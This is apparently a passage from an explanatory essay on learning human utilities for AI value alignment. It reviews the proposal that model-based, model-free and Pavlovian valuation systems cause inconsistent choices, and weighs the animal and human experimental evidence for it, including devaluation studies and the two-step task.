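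The observer can do better by interfering, at least if the player has confirmation bias and dismisses losses on a machine they already trust. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of forced losses on such a machine will distinguish a biased player, who keeps playing it, from an unbiased one, who gives up on it. The observer can't use this test to detect a player who sometimes mistakes wins for losses but never the reverse, because that player sees forced losses correctly. To choose a test that works, the observer already needs a good idea of what the player is getting wrong.

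## What is the proposal that separate valuation systems cause the inconsistency?

A theory of where people's errors come from would help designers know what to look for. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) borrow one from neuroscience in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They suggest that people's choices conflict because the brain values options in several ways at once. They think only one of these ways may match what people would want on reflection.

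### A hidden utility function, maybe

Muehlhauser and Helm spend most of their chapter arguing that human values are too complex to write down as goals for a very powerful machine. They would rather extrapolate people's values, which means working out what people would want if they knew more and had resolved the contradictions among their desires. A consistent utility function would be a convenient starting point. Economists had tried and failed to extract such functions from behaviour, and Muehlhauser and Helm blame the failure on "a pandemonium of competing valuation systems" behind the behaviour.

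One of those systems, the model-based one, works out where each action is likely to lead and how much the person wants that outcome now. This takes a lot of computation, so systems that need less of it evolved first, and they still influence choices. People might therefore have a "hidden" utility function in the model-based system that their behaviour expresses only some of the time. Nielsen and Jensen treated departures from the true utility function as random. Muehlhauser and Helm propose to attribute them to the other systems instead, and to use neuroscience to predict when, and how far, those systems have "overruled" the model-based one. Because the firing of brain cells varies by chance, they accept that a final model of human choice will also need a random component.

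The proposal is very tentative. The key passage begins with "what if" and describes a hidden function that "may" exist. Finding it would be only a preliminary step towards extrapolating values. The chapter doesn't give an algorithm, and Muehlhauser knew of nobody in AI who had tried to build one. Muehlhauser's post *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012) lists what was still unknown: how the systems interact, how their valuations combine into a choice, and whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function. It also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that love and friendship might come from the other systems.

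The post makes a stronger claim about the science, which it describes as part of "the leading theory of choice in the human brain". One reader asked for evidence that this was the leading theory. Another had read part of the main source, a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, and thought Dayan inferred the separate systems mostly from behaviour.

### Looking ahead and looking back

Dayan's chapter describes three systems: model-based, model-free and Pavlovian. The first two can be compared in a standard experiment with rats. A hungry rat presses a lever, a pellet drops into a tray, and the rat goes to the tray and eats. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) represents this as a small tree of situations connected by actions.

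Model-based valuation searches the tree, using a version of the Bellman equation without discounting:

Q(s, a) = Σ(s′) P(s′ | s, a) × max(a′) Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action available in the next state s′. At the end of a branch, the value is simply how much the animal wants that outcome now. If a pellet is worth 1, going to a full tray is worth 1, so pressing the lever, which fills the tray, is also worth 1. Going to the tray without pressing first is worth 0. A tree this small is easy to search, but a person with three options at each of ten steps would have 59,049 sequences to consider.

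Model-free valuation avoids the search by storing one number for each action and adjusting it after each result:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that followed and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, which is positive when the result was better than expected. With α = 0.2 and a reward of 1 each time, a value that starts at 0 rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and reaches 0.89 after ten rewards. Daw and colleagues note that learning from prediction errors accounts well for the activity of dopamine-releasing brain cells.

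When the reward comes several steps later, the stored value of the next action stands in for it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max(a′) Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where γ is the discount factor. The rat gets nothing at the moment it presses the lever, so the lever can gain value only from the tray. If γ = 1, the first pellet raises the value of going to the tray to 0.2 and leaves the lever at 0. After three pellets the tray is at 0.49 and the lever at only 0.10. Model-free valuation therefore needs more experience than planning does, because each lesson has to work its way back one step at a time. In return, choosing an action takes no more than comparing a few stored numbers.

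Muehlhauser's post mistakenly describes the model-free system as also learning a model of the environment. The model-free system stores how rewarding an action was, but not what the reward was.

### Poisoned cheese

The two systems can give different values because that record is missing. In Dayan's example, as quoted in Muehlhauser's post, an animal learns to press a lever for cheese, and then someone poisons the cheese. Suppose the animal knows this, and eating the cheese is now worth −1 to it. A search of the tree shows that pressing leads to cheese and that the best option is then to leave the cheese alone, so the value of pressing falls from 1 to 0 at once.

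The stored value of pressing is still 1 after the animal learns about the poison, because nothing connects that value to cheese. It can change only when the animal presses the lever again and experiences the result. If not pressing is worth 0 and the animal follows Boltzmann choice with β = 5, it will press 99 percent of the time under model-free control. Under model-based control, it will be indifferent and press half the time.

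An observer could see this animal press for the cheese and then refuse to eat it. Treated as revealed preferences, the two choices form a cycle, because pressing implies that the animal prefers cheese to nothing and refusing implies the opposite. Yet the animal's wants at that moment are consistent. Dayan makes this point with the term "Platonic" utility, a single underlying utility function that all the systems might share. Even if they share one, their choices can differ, because the stored values record what the animal wanted when it learned them.

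### Chicks that chase their food away

Pavlovian valuation is tied to a few built-in responses, chiefly approaching attractive things and withdrawing from unpleasant ones. In *Values and actions in aversion*, Dayan and Seymour describe these responses as powerful but inflexible alternatives to learning by trial and error, specified in advance by evolution. An animal doesn't have to learn that food is worth approaching, but it may approach food even when that is the wrong way to get it.

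In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) built a runway where 20 hungry chicks could reach a food cup only by walking away from it. The cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far, so a chick that stepped 5 centimetres towards the cup ended up 5 centimetres further from it. For another 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking twice the usual distance towards it. Each chick had 100 trials of up to a minute, spread over ten days.

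The chicks in the reversed runway kept chasing the cup away. They reached it in 22 percent of trials when everything they could see moved with the cup, and in 35 percent when only the cup moved. The other chicks succeeded in 94 and 99 percent. When Hershberger switched the machinery off, all the groups reached the food in at least 96 percent of trials, so the chicks in the reversed runway could walk to a cup that stayed still.

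Dayan, not Hershberger, interpreted this as a Pavlovian conflict between valuation systems. Hershberger thought that an animal acts to make what it sees match what it intends to see, and that the runway made the chicks' usual corrections increase the mismatch instead of reducing it. Dayan's statement that animals "cannot help but approach" food in such conditions is also a little strong, since the chicks reached it in a fifth to a third of trials.

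Pigeons are a clearer example. If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons start to peck the key, although pecking has no effect on the food. Experimenters then withheld food on any trial in which a pigeon pecked. The pigeons pecked less but did not stop, so they lost food. No peck under this rule was followed by food, so a stored value can't easily explain the pecking.

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, model this as a competition between learned values and a built-in urge:

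P(hold back) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[(1 − λ)(Q_hold − Q_peck) − λV]))

V is the average reward the pigeon has come to expect when the key lights up, and λ is the weight of the urge, from 0 to 1. If λ is 0, this is ordinary Boltzmann choice between holding back, which is worth 1, and pecking, which is worth 0. With β = 5, the pigeon then holds back 99 percent of the time. With λ = 0.2 the rate settles at about 95 percent, and with λ = 0.8 at about 38 percent. It settles because more pecking brings less food, which lowers V and weakens the urge.

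### Which system is in charge?

When the systems disagree, something has to decide between them. Daw and colleagues propose a rule for the model-based and model-free systems, which is that the less uncertain one controls the choice. In their model, each system produces an estimate of an action's value and a variance, which measures how far off the estimate might be:

Q(s, a) = the model-based estimate if its variance is smaller, otherwise the model-free estimate

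The animal then uses the selected estimates to pick an action by Boltzmann choice. Uncertainty here means ignorance about an action's value, not risk. An animal that knows a lever gives a reward exactly half the time faces a risk, but it isn't uncertain about the lever's value.

Both systems' value estimates start out uncertain and become more certain with experience. Some uncertainty always remains, because the world may change and old observations gradually become less relevant. The model-based system makes better use of each observation, so its estimates are more certain early on. But searching a tree involves approximations, and Daw and colleagues assume that these add some uncertainty at each step of the search. The model-free system avoids this added uncertainty because it looks up a stored value. After long training, its estimates can therefore become more certain than the model-based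 ones, at least for actions several steps from the reward.

The model reproduces a pattern found in devaluation experiments on rats. Experimenters trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unattractive by letting the rats eat their fill of it or by pairing it with illness. During the later test, pressing the lever delivered no food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about the result of pressing.

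| Training and action | System in control in the model | Rats' behaviour after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate training, pressing a lever | Model-based | Press less |
| Long training, pressing a lever | Model-free | Keep pressing |
| Long training with two actions for two foods | Model-based | Respond less for the devalued food |
| Long training, going to the food tray | Model-based | Go less |

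In the third row, the rats' experience is spread over more actions, so the model-free system never becomes as reliable as the tree search. In the fourth, going to the tray is so few steps from getting the food that there is hardly any tree to search. The evidence is weakest for this row, because the effect in the main experiment was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of rats.

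The effects of brain damage in rats support the idea that the systems can work separately. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but continue to respond to devaluation even after long training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, by contrast, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. Daw and colleagues knew all these results when they built the model, and aimed to match the general pattern rather than the exact numbers. Their proposed rule is one of several possibilities. They mention that the brain might instead average the two estimates, with more weight on the more certain one.

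Daw and colleagues also describe the model-free system more favorably than Muehlhauser and Helm do. The 2012 chapter calls the systems that need less computation "blind" and "stupid" compared with the model-based one. According to Daw and colleagues, "both controllers are pursuing identical rational ends", and the model-free system takes over when its estimate is likely to be more accurate. If so, many of the choices it controls will be good. It leads to bad choices mostly when something has changed since it learned its values.

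### Errors with a time and a direction

Suppose the commuter has cycled to work for years, and the stored values are 1 for a dry ride and 0.65 for the bus. Then a knee injury makes cycling painful, which lowers the utility of a dry ride to 0.3. With the new utilities, Boltzmann choice with β = 10 gives a 3 percent chance of cycling on a dry morning. If the model-free system is in control, the choice depends on the stored values instead, and the chance is 97 percent. With α = 0.2, it takes four painful rides for the stored value of cycling to fall below that of the bus.

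An analyst who treated those first mornings as noisy evidence of a fixed preference would conclude that the commuter prefers a painful ride to the bus. Lowering β wouldn't help, because a habit can make someone choose the worse option nearly every time, which no value of β can reproduce. The habit also violates Skalse and Abate's condition for finding the best policy, because the best action is no longer the one chosen most often.

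The errors also differ in direction. If the cost of a taxi made it worth 0.3, the same as cycling, Boltzmann choice would make the commuter equally likely to choose either. Habit favours only actions that were rewarded in the past, so it won't lead a commuter who has never taken a taxi to work to take one by mistake. Pavlovian errors are towards attractive things and away from unpleasant ones.

The multiple-system model also predicts that errors should be common just after a change in what someone wants, if the change follows long practice in stable conditions. Frequent changes should make errors less common, because they make past experience less relevant, which hurts the model-free system more. Errors should also be common when people are distracted. Daw and colleagues predict that a demanding second task will discourage planning and leave more choices to stored values, although in 2005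 nobody had yet tried this in devaluation experiments on animals. When nothing has changed and nobody is distracted, the model-based and model-free systems should usually agree, and choices should be consistent and sensible.

Pavlovian errors often depend on how close the attractive thing is. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler placed food on the far side of a boomerang-shaped fence. Dogs released at a distance ran around the fence and ate the food, but dogs released close to the food ran straight at it and got stuck. Practice can make these errors more common. The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland taught animals to drop an object down a chute for food. The animals learned to do it, but later had trouble letting go of the object, which they had come to associate with food. Dayan and colleagues suggest that this happens because an animal that plans explicitly considers what it would lose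 by giving in to an urge, which may make the urge easier to override. Once habit has replaced planning, the urge competes only with a stored number. They offer this as a hypothesis to test with experiments on brain lesions.

Random errors don't produce these patterns. If a person's errors are random, an analyst should expect their choices to be about as unreliable the day after a change as a month later, unless there is a separate reason to think that β has changed.

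### Which inconsistencies could this explain?

Of the four kinds of inconsistency, the proposal fits reversals over time best. A person planning the week on Sunday isn't thinking about the sofa, and books the gym class. On Friday the sofa is a few steps away, and it has a high stored value from years of evenings spent on it. Dayan and colleagues give the similar example of someone who is diverted by a cream bun in a bakery on the way to work. They disagree with the economists George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, who attribute such lapses to an emotional system that has only short-term goals. In Dayan and colleagues' account, the Pavlovian system can have the same goals as the other systems. It looks short-sighted because it can do little except approach or withdraw, and the things it approaches tend to be nearby.

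The Pavlovian account explains Alice's doughnut differently from the algorithm of Evans and colleagues, which assumes hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, she gives in because the doughnut is only a minute away. Under the Pavlovian account, the sight and smell of the shop also matter, so she should give in less often if the shop is open but has its shutters down. Both explanations could be right. Dayan and colleagues don't claim that Pavlovian responses cause all hyperbolic discounting, because people also discount this way in purely cognitive tasks, where there is nothing to approach. Some conflicts between immediate and later outcomes may even occur within model-based valuation. A dieter considering an unfamiliar dessert has no habit of eating it, but can foresee both its taste and its effect on their weight, and be torn between them.

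Separate valuation systems can explain only some cases of people changing their answer to the same question. Someone who plans when rested and follows habits when tired could easily order salad one day and soup the next. The deliberate switching in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment is harder to explain this way, since a few repeats in a row leave little time for a habit to form or go out of date.

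Cycles could occur if different systems controlled different comparisons. For instance, a person might plan when choosing between A and B or between B and C, but pick C over A out of habit because that choice comes up every day. Few people choose between flats often enough to form such a habit. Tversky's students also chose between gambles that were unfamiliar, at least at first, and one student could describe the rule that led to the cycles. Their cycles look more like a flaw in how they compared options than interference from an older system.

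The proposal fits framing effects least obviously, even though Muehlhauser and Helm use them to introduce it. A Pavlovian attraction to the word "lean" and aversion to the word "fat" could explain a shopper's choice, but Muehlhauser and Helm don't suggest this mechanism, and the shopper might choose the same way after thinking it over carefully. Model-based valuation starts from a description of the options, so a different description can change the result without any influence from another system. Earlier in the chapter, they report that the brain usually seems to encode value relative to a shifting reference point, such as what a person is looking at or believes they own. If that is also true of the model-based system, its valuations could change with the label on the pack, and removing the influence of the other two systems would not make the shopper's choices consistent.

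## What is the evidence for model-based and model-free valuation in people?

Most of the evidence behind the multiple-system proposal came from rats, chicks and pigeons. The proposal can help someone learn a person's utilities only if it also holds for people and an observer can tell from a person's behaviour how much each system contributed. Experiments give good evidence that people can plan and that they tend to repeat choices that were just rewarded. It is less clear that this repetition comes from stored values, or that anyone can reliably measure each system's contribution in one person.

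### Pressing for an unwanted snack

The most direct test repeats the rats' devaluation experiment on people, as Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty did in 2009. Their participants pressed buttons to earn two snacks. Some participants trained for a short time and others for much longer, and then they all ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those with little training pressed less for that snack, while those with long training kept pressing for both, much as overtrained rats do.

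In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits in people through long training, including attempts to reproduce Tricomi's result. People presumably do form habits, but a few sessions of button pressing may be too little practice compared with years of cycling to work. The tasks may also be so simple that people guess what the experimenter is testing as soon as they have eaten their fill. Still, the classic evidence for a model-free system in rats is that habits strengthen with practice, and laboratory studies have found little evidence of this in people.

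Even a clear positive result would be ambiguous. In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, Collins and Cockburn (2020) point out that a planner has to identify a goal, search for a way to reach it and act on the plan. Someone who fails at any of these steps, perhaps because they forgot that they were full, can look as if they never plan. A devaluation experiment also changes what a person wants only once or twice, which leaves little data to distinguish these explanations.

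### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that repeatedly separates planning from stored values in the same person. Each trial has two choices. The participant first picks one of two Tibetan characters, A or B. A leads to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and a blue screen 30 percent of the time, and B does the opposite. Researchers call the 70 percent outcomes common transitions and the 30 percent outcomes rare transitions. Each screen offers two more characters, and the one the participant picks pays either a pound coin or nothing.

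Each of the four characters on the coloured screens has its own chance of paying, between 25 and 75 percent. After every trial the computer shifts each chance at random, typically by two or three percentage points, so participants have to keep learning. The links between A, B and the colours stay the same throughout.

Seventeen adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner, in three blocks of 67, with two seconds to respond. They had already practised for 50 trials with different characters. They knew that each first character led mainly to one screen and that these links would stay fixed, but they had to find out which screen it was. They also knew that the chances of winning would change. They took home a fifth of the coins they won.

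Suppose a participant picks A, reaches the blue screen by a rare transition and wins a pound. Model-free valuation raises the value of the choices that came before the win, including A. Model-based valuation raises the value of the character on the blue screen, and B is the best way back to that screen. Someone who plans should therefore be more likely to switch to B after this win.

For example, let the better character on each coloured screen be worth 0.5 beforehand, and let the win raise the one on the blue screen to 0.7. For a planner, A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. A simple model-free learner raises A itself from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves B at 0.5. The mixing weight w combines the two valuations:

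value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

With w = 0.39, A comes to about 0.65 and B to about 0.55. If the participant then follows Boltzmann choice with β = 5, and a loss lowers values by as much as a win raises them, the chance of picking A again is:

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free only | Model-based only | Mixture (w = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 73% | 60% | 68% |
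| Rare transition, win | 73% | 40% | 61% |
| Common transition, no win | 27% | 40% | 32% |
| Rare transition, no win | 27% | 60% | 39% |

A purely model-free learner responds only to winning, whereas for a pure planner a rare transition reverses the effect of winning. As a group, the participants behaved partly like each. They repeated their first choice more often after a win, and this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, with both results highly significant. Individually, the effect of winning was clear in 14 of the 17 participants and the dependence on the transition in 10, but only seven clearly showed both.

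When Daw and colleagues fitted the mixture to each person's choices, the median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the participants lay between 0.29 and 0.59. The model assumes that both systems value the options on every trial and that w stays constant, so w is the weight on the model-based values, not the share of choices that people planned. But a person who planned on some trials and followed stored values on the others could produce a similar pattern.

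### Separate signals, mixed values

Choices alone can't show whether the brain has two valuation systems or one that mixes both kinds of valuation, so researchers have also looked for two signals in brain scans. In *States versus Rewards* (Gläscher, Daw and colleagues, 2010), 18 people first learned where actions led without earning anything. For 80 trials, they pressed the buttons they were told to press and saw which pictures came next. The experimenters then told them that the final pictures were worth 0, 10 or 25 cents, and let them choose freely for another 80 trials.

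A model-free learner would have no basis for choosing at the start of the free trials, because no button had yet earned anything. But 13 of the 18 people made the best first choice. That result is only just significant, since 18 coin tosses would give at least 13 heads almost 5 percent of the time. The later choices are better evidence. Gläscher and colleagues could predict them better from the sequence of pictures each person had actually seen in the unrewarded trials than from 99.6 percent of shuffled sequences. People had evidently learned something about where the buttons led without being rewarded.

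A planner corrects its map of the task using surprising transitions. The surprise is one minus the probability the person gave the transition, so if they thought a button led to a picture 70 percent of the time, the surprise when it appears is 0.3. Activity in two outer regions of the brain, the lateral prefrontal cortex and part of the parietal cortex, rose and fell with this surprise. Activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, followed reward prediction errors and showed no sign of the surprise signal. A 2021 study with scans from 28 people, *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, again found the two signals in different places, although the surprise signal appeared in a somewhat different set of regions.

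The brain therefore seems to learn about the map and about rewards in partly separate ways, but the values themselves are harder to separate. Daw and colleagues found a blend of model-free and model-based predictions in the ventral striatum, where they had expected a purely model-free signal. People whose choices were more model-based also had a more model-based signal in that region, though with 17 people the strength of the relationship is uncertain. A scan of blood oxygen also can't show whether both parts of the blend come from dopamine cells, because other inputs to the region affect blood oxygen too.

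One explanation they suggest is that planning trains the stored values. The brain would work out how good an action is by looking ahead, then save the answer so it needn't plan next time. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) discuss a related idea from computer science, called Dyna, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. In Dyna, a model-free learner practises on imaginary experience that a model generates. Brains might do this during rest and sleep, when cells that represent places repeat earlier patterns of activity. An animal that knew about the poisoned cheese could then lose interest in the lever overnight without pressing it again.

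If planning trains the stored values, then some habits come from conclusions the person reached earlier by planning. These habits could be out of date, but they would still carry information about how the planning system valued the options. This counts against the view that several foolish systems overrule a wise one.

### Distraction, practice and stakes

In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan predicted that a demanding second task would make people rely more on stored values. Ross Otto and colleagues tested this in *The Curse of Planning* (2013). On some trials of the two-step task, participants also had to remember two numbers, one larger in value and the other larger in print, and then report which side one of these had appeared on. On these trials, choices depended strongly on whether the previous trial had been rewarded and showed almost no sign of planning. Peter Smittenaar and colleagues found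 a similar shift away from planning when they used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex. Because they changed the brain's activity, their result is better evidence that the region contributes to planning than a scan would be.

Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, found in two studies that a distracting second task no longer impaired planning in people who had already trained on the two-step task. Practice therefore seems to have made planning easier for people, the opposite of its effect on the rats, at least in a task whose payoffs keep changing. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that training on the task left the balance much as it was.

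Distraction may also just make people less accurate. In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load*, 56 people learned when to press a button and when to hold back, sometimes while keeping a series of earlier items in mind. The memory task slowed their learning and made their choices more random. It didn't make people more Pavlovian, meaning more inclined to act for a gain and freeze when facing a loss. Some of a distracted person's bad choices may therefore come from ordinary randomness, which a lower β describes, rather than from an older system taking over.

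Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty (2014) proposed that the brain balances the two systems by tracking how accurate each one's recent predictions have been and giving more weight to the more reliable one. In their model, the model-free system also has a built-in advantage because it takes less effort. The model blends the two systems using one weight for all actions, whereas the 2005 model selects one system separately for each action. Activity in a lower part of the lateral prefrontal cortex followed the estimated reliabilities. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, found that people planned more as a task became more complex, but reverted to model-free choice when it was also very uncertain where their actions would lead.

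The experiment by Gläscher and colleagues fits the idea that people rely more on stored values when conditions are stable. Its payoffs stayed fixed, and in the best-fitting model the weight on planning started at 0.63 and halved about every eight trials. Daw and colleagues saw no such trend in the two-step task, where the payoffs keep changing.

People may also plan less when planning gains them little. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated 1,000 players of the original two-step task, from purely model-free to purely model-based, and found that the more model-based players earned no more than the others. Among 197 human players, those with a higher w earned no more either. In this task, the first choice affects the chance of winning only slightly, and a single win or loss is weak evidence about that chance, which may have changed by the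 next trial.

They therefore designed a version in which planning increases reward. Each trial begins on one of two starting screens, and both screens offer one option that always leads to place X and another that always leads to place Y. Rewards vary in points instead of being all or nothing. After finding a large reward at X, a planner will head for X next time from either screen, whereas a model-free learner becomes more likely to do so only from the screen where that trial began. In this version, people who planned more earned more points, and people planned more overall than in the original version.

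Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman then varied the stakes in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), multiplying the rewards by five on some trials and telling people so beforehand. Players of the new version planned more on the high-stakes trials, but players of the original version, where planning doesn't increase rewards, did not. Theories based only on reliability can't easily explain this, because a larger prize makes neither system's predictions more accurate. People seem instead to weigh the benefit of planning against its effort. A low w could then reflect a sensible decision to save effort for something else.

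### Planning with a muddled map

Researchers who use the two-step task assume that a planner knows how the task works. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) asked what happens when a planner is confused. They were originally studying habits, as they explain in a later post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*. In their first experiment, winning sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither system predicts, so they suspected that the participants had misunderstood the task.

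So they replaced the abstract instructions with stories. In one, the player is a musician who flies by magic carpet to one of two mountains and plays for genies, who sometimes pay with a gold coin. In the other, the player travels by spaceship. Both stories gave a reason why a trip occasionally ends in the wrong place. The probabilities were the same as in the original task, but the fitted mixing weights were very different:

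| Version | People | Median w | Middle half of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 17 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Replication by Kool and colleagues | 206 | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet story | 21 | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship story | 24 | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

They also simulated players who only planned but misunderstood the task. One type believed that a particular first symbol was unlucky and that it halved the value of whatever came after it. Another learned more from trials with a common transition (a learning rate of 0.8) than from trials with a rare one (0.2). The standard analyses misclassified both as mixtures of planning and model-free valuation.

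In the earlier example, when the second type of player wins after a common transition, they raise the winning character's value from 0.5 to 0.9 and repeat the first choice 69 percent of the time. When they win after a rare transition, they raise the value only to 0.6 and repeat the first choice 45 percent of the time. The average after a win is therefore 57 percent. After a loss, they repeat the first choice 31 percent of the time if the transition was common and 55 percent if it was rare, an average of 43 percent. A planner who learned equally from both kinds of transition would average 50 percent after both wins and losses. The gap between 57 and 43 percent looks like an effect of stored values, even though this player stores no value for the first choice.

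Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) conclude in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that people given detailed instructions show little, if any, simple model-free influence. The small effect of winning that remained in the spaceship version of the task did not look model-free, because a win influenced the next choice about equally whether or not the opening picture changed. Different pictures could mean the same thing, but a model-free value stored for one picture should not carry over to another.

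But the stories don't always work so well. Other researchers gave the magic carpet story to 59 students and again found a mixture, with a significantly lower w than in the first carpet experiment. Leaving out students who got questions about the rules wrong made no meaningful difference. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found that people's mouse movements showed they knew the task's structure even when they didn't choose accordingly, which is another problem for the idea that confusion explains everything.

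How much people plan still depends heavily on what they know about the task. Castro Rodrigues (2022) tested people before and after explaining how a version of the task worked. Before the explanation, they began by repeating choices that had been rewarded, and few learned from experience to plan. The explanation greatly increased planning. So w partly measures how well someone understands the situation, and the same person could have a low w in an unfamiliar task and a high w after two minutes of instruction.

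### More than two ways to choose

Choices can also be misclassified for reasons other than confusion. Collins and Cockburn list several ways in which model-free learning can look like planning. A learner might use memory to distinguish situations that look alike, and store a separate value for each. Or it might store where each action tends to lead, and multiply this by what those outcomes are worth now. An animal that stored outcomes this way would stop pressing a lever for cheese as soon as it knew the cheese was poisoned, even though it never searched through possible sequences of actions. It would react slowly only if someone rewired the lever, because its record of where the lever leads would be out of date.

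Some strategies involve neither system. A person might repeat a choice after each win and switch after each loss, which requires remembering only the last trial. They might also believe that a win is more likely after a loss. An analysis with only two categories still has to assign these people a value of w, but that value won't describe what they are doing. Collins and Cockburn argue that learning varies along many more dimensions than a single scale from model-free to model-based can capture.

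People can also combine planning and stored values within a single choice. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum* used a three-step task and found that people planned part of the way ahead, then used stored values for the rest. They planned fewer steps ahead under time pressure. A chess player does something similar when they look a few moves ahead and then judge the position by experience. Because the evaluation of such a plan depends on stored values, removing the model-free part would leave the plan incomplete.

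People can even take their model-free tendencies into account when they plan. In a task from *Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities* (Moran, Keramati and Dolan, 2021), people periodically decided which of several options should carry higher rewards. They tended to assign these to the options they were currently inclined to repeat, as if they expected their habits to influence their later choices. Beth similarly anticipated her own habit when she avoided the doughnut shop on her way to the café.

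A deeper objection is that habits may not involve values at all. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call the usual pairing of habits with model-free learning "tenuous". An older idea in psychology is that people form habits through repetition alone. In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned this idea into a model in which an action becomes more habitual with each repetition, whatever the result.

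If the injured commuter cycles because of a stored value, each painful ride lowers that value, whereas a habit of pure repetition gets stronger with each ride, painful or not. The habit weakens only when the commuter takes the bus for some other reason, such as having thought about the knee. A stored value is also better evidence of what the person used to like than a count of past rides, since someone could have started cycling because the buses were on strike.

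In the original two-step data, people tended to repeat their first-stage choice from the previous trial regardless of what had followed it, and this was one of the most significant effects in the analysis. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) describes people's choices in another task as a combination of planning and a counter that goes up by one each time they take a particular action in a given context. Early choices in a new context depend mainly on expected rewards, and repetition has more influence later.

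Anne Collins has since gone further, arguing that working memory and a habit of repeating earlier choices together explain learning that researchers had attributed to model-free values in experiments where people learn which button goes with which picture. If that is right, the model-free system may contribute much less to human choices than the fitted weights suggest, even where people don't plan.

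Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar (2025) used a computer to look for the strategy instead. They trained very small neural networks to predict the choices of individual people and animals in several learning tasks, and the networks often predicted better than the standard models. The hybrid model of planning and stored values therefore misses some regular patterns in behaviour that are simple enough for a tiny network to represent. Better prediction doesn't by itself show which part of the behaviour the person would regard as a mistake.

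### How stable is one person's weight?

The experiments above mostly compare groups, and a group average can be accurate even if each individual estimate is poor. But interpreting one person's choices requires an accurate estimate of that person's w.

About 60 of the 201 trials in a two-step session have a rare transition, and about half of those end in a reward. These roughly 30 trials are the clearest test of planning after a win. In the earlier example, someone with a w of 0.39 repeats their choice after a rewarded rare transition 61 percent of the time, and someone with a w of zero does so 73 percent of the time. With 30 trials the standard error is about nine percentage points, so a difference of 12 points is hard to detect. Fitting the full model helps because it uses all the trials, but it also requires estimating learning rates, randomness and the tendency to repeat.

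In 2019, Nitzan Shahar and colleagues found that individual estimates of planning from the standard task were not very stable. The estimates became substantially more stable when the researchers analysed response times as well as choices and collected more trials than usual. In the large replication in the table above, a quarter of the participants had an estimated w of zero. Some of them may never have planned, but others may have been confused, inattentive or unlucky in their sequence of trials.

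Even a precise w might not measure what it is supposed to. Claire Gillan and colleagues (2015) gave the same people a two-step task and a devaluation test. People who showed more signs of planning in the two-step task were also better at abandoning an action when its reward lost its value. But the strength of their signs of model-free valuation did not predict how habitual they were. The two-step task therefore seems better at detecting planning than at identifying what people do when they aren't planning.

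### From Tibetan characters to ordinary choices

Of these findings, people's ability to plan is the most likely to carry over to daily life. People used knowledge of where their actions led even when they had learned it without reward, and they did so more when they understood the situation and when planning brought more reward. In a large online study in 2016, Gillan and colleagues also found that people with more compulsive symptoms tended to plan less in the two-step task, so performance on the task is at least somewhat related to behaviour outside it.

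The size of w is much less likely to carry over. Participants in the two-step task choose between meaningless characters for small sums, and planning earns them nothing extra. Someone deciding where to live has far more to gain from thinking ahead, and has no long history of rewards from renting flat A. Someone travelling to work may have made the same trip a thousand times, far more practice than any of these experiments provided. A weight measured in the laboratory could therefore underestimate how much people rely on planning when they choose a flat, and overestimate it when they commute.

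The task also leaves out most of what makes everyday choices inconsistent. It has no delays of days or months, no differing labels for the same thing and nothing tempting to approach, so it can't measure how much Pavlovian valuation contributes to eating a doughnut. Its method depends on rare transitions, which show whether a person credits an action or its usual result. A shop's sales records seldom show what a customer expected a purchase to lead to or whether the outcome was a surprise.

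## How would an algorithm use the neuroscience to infer utilities?

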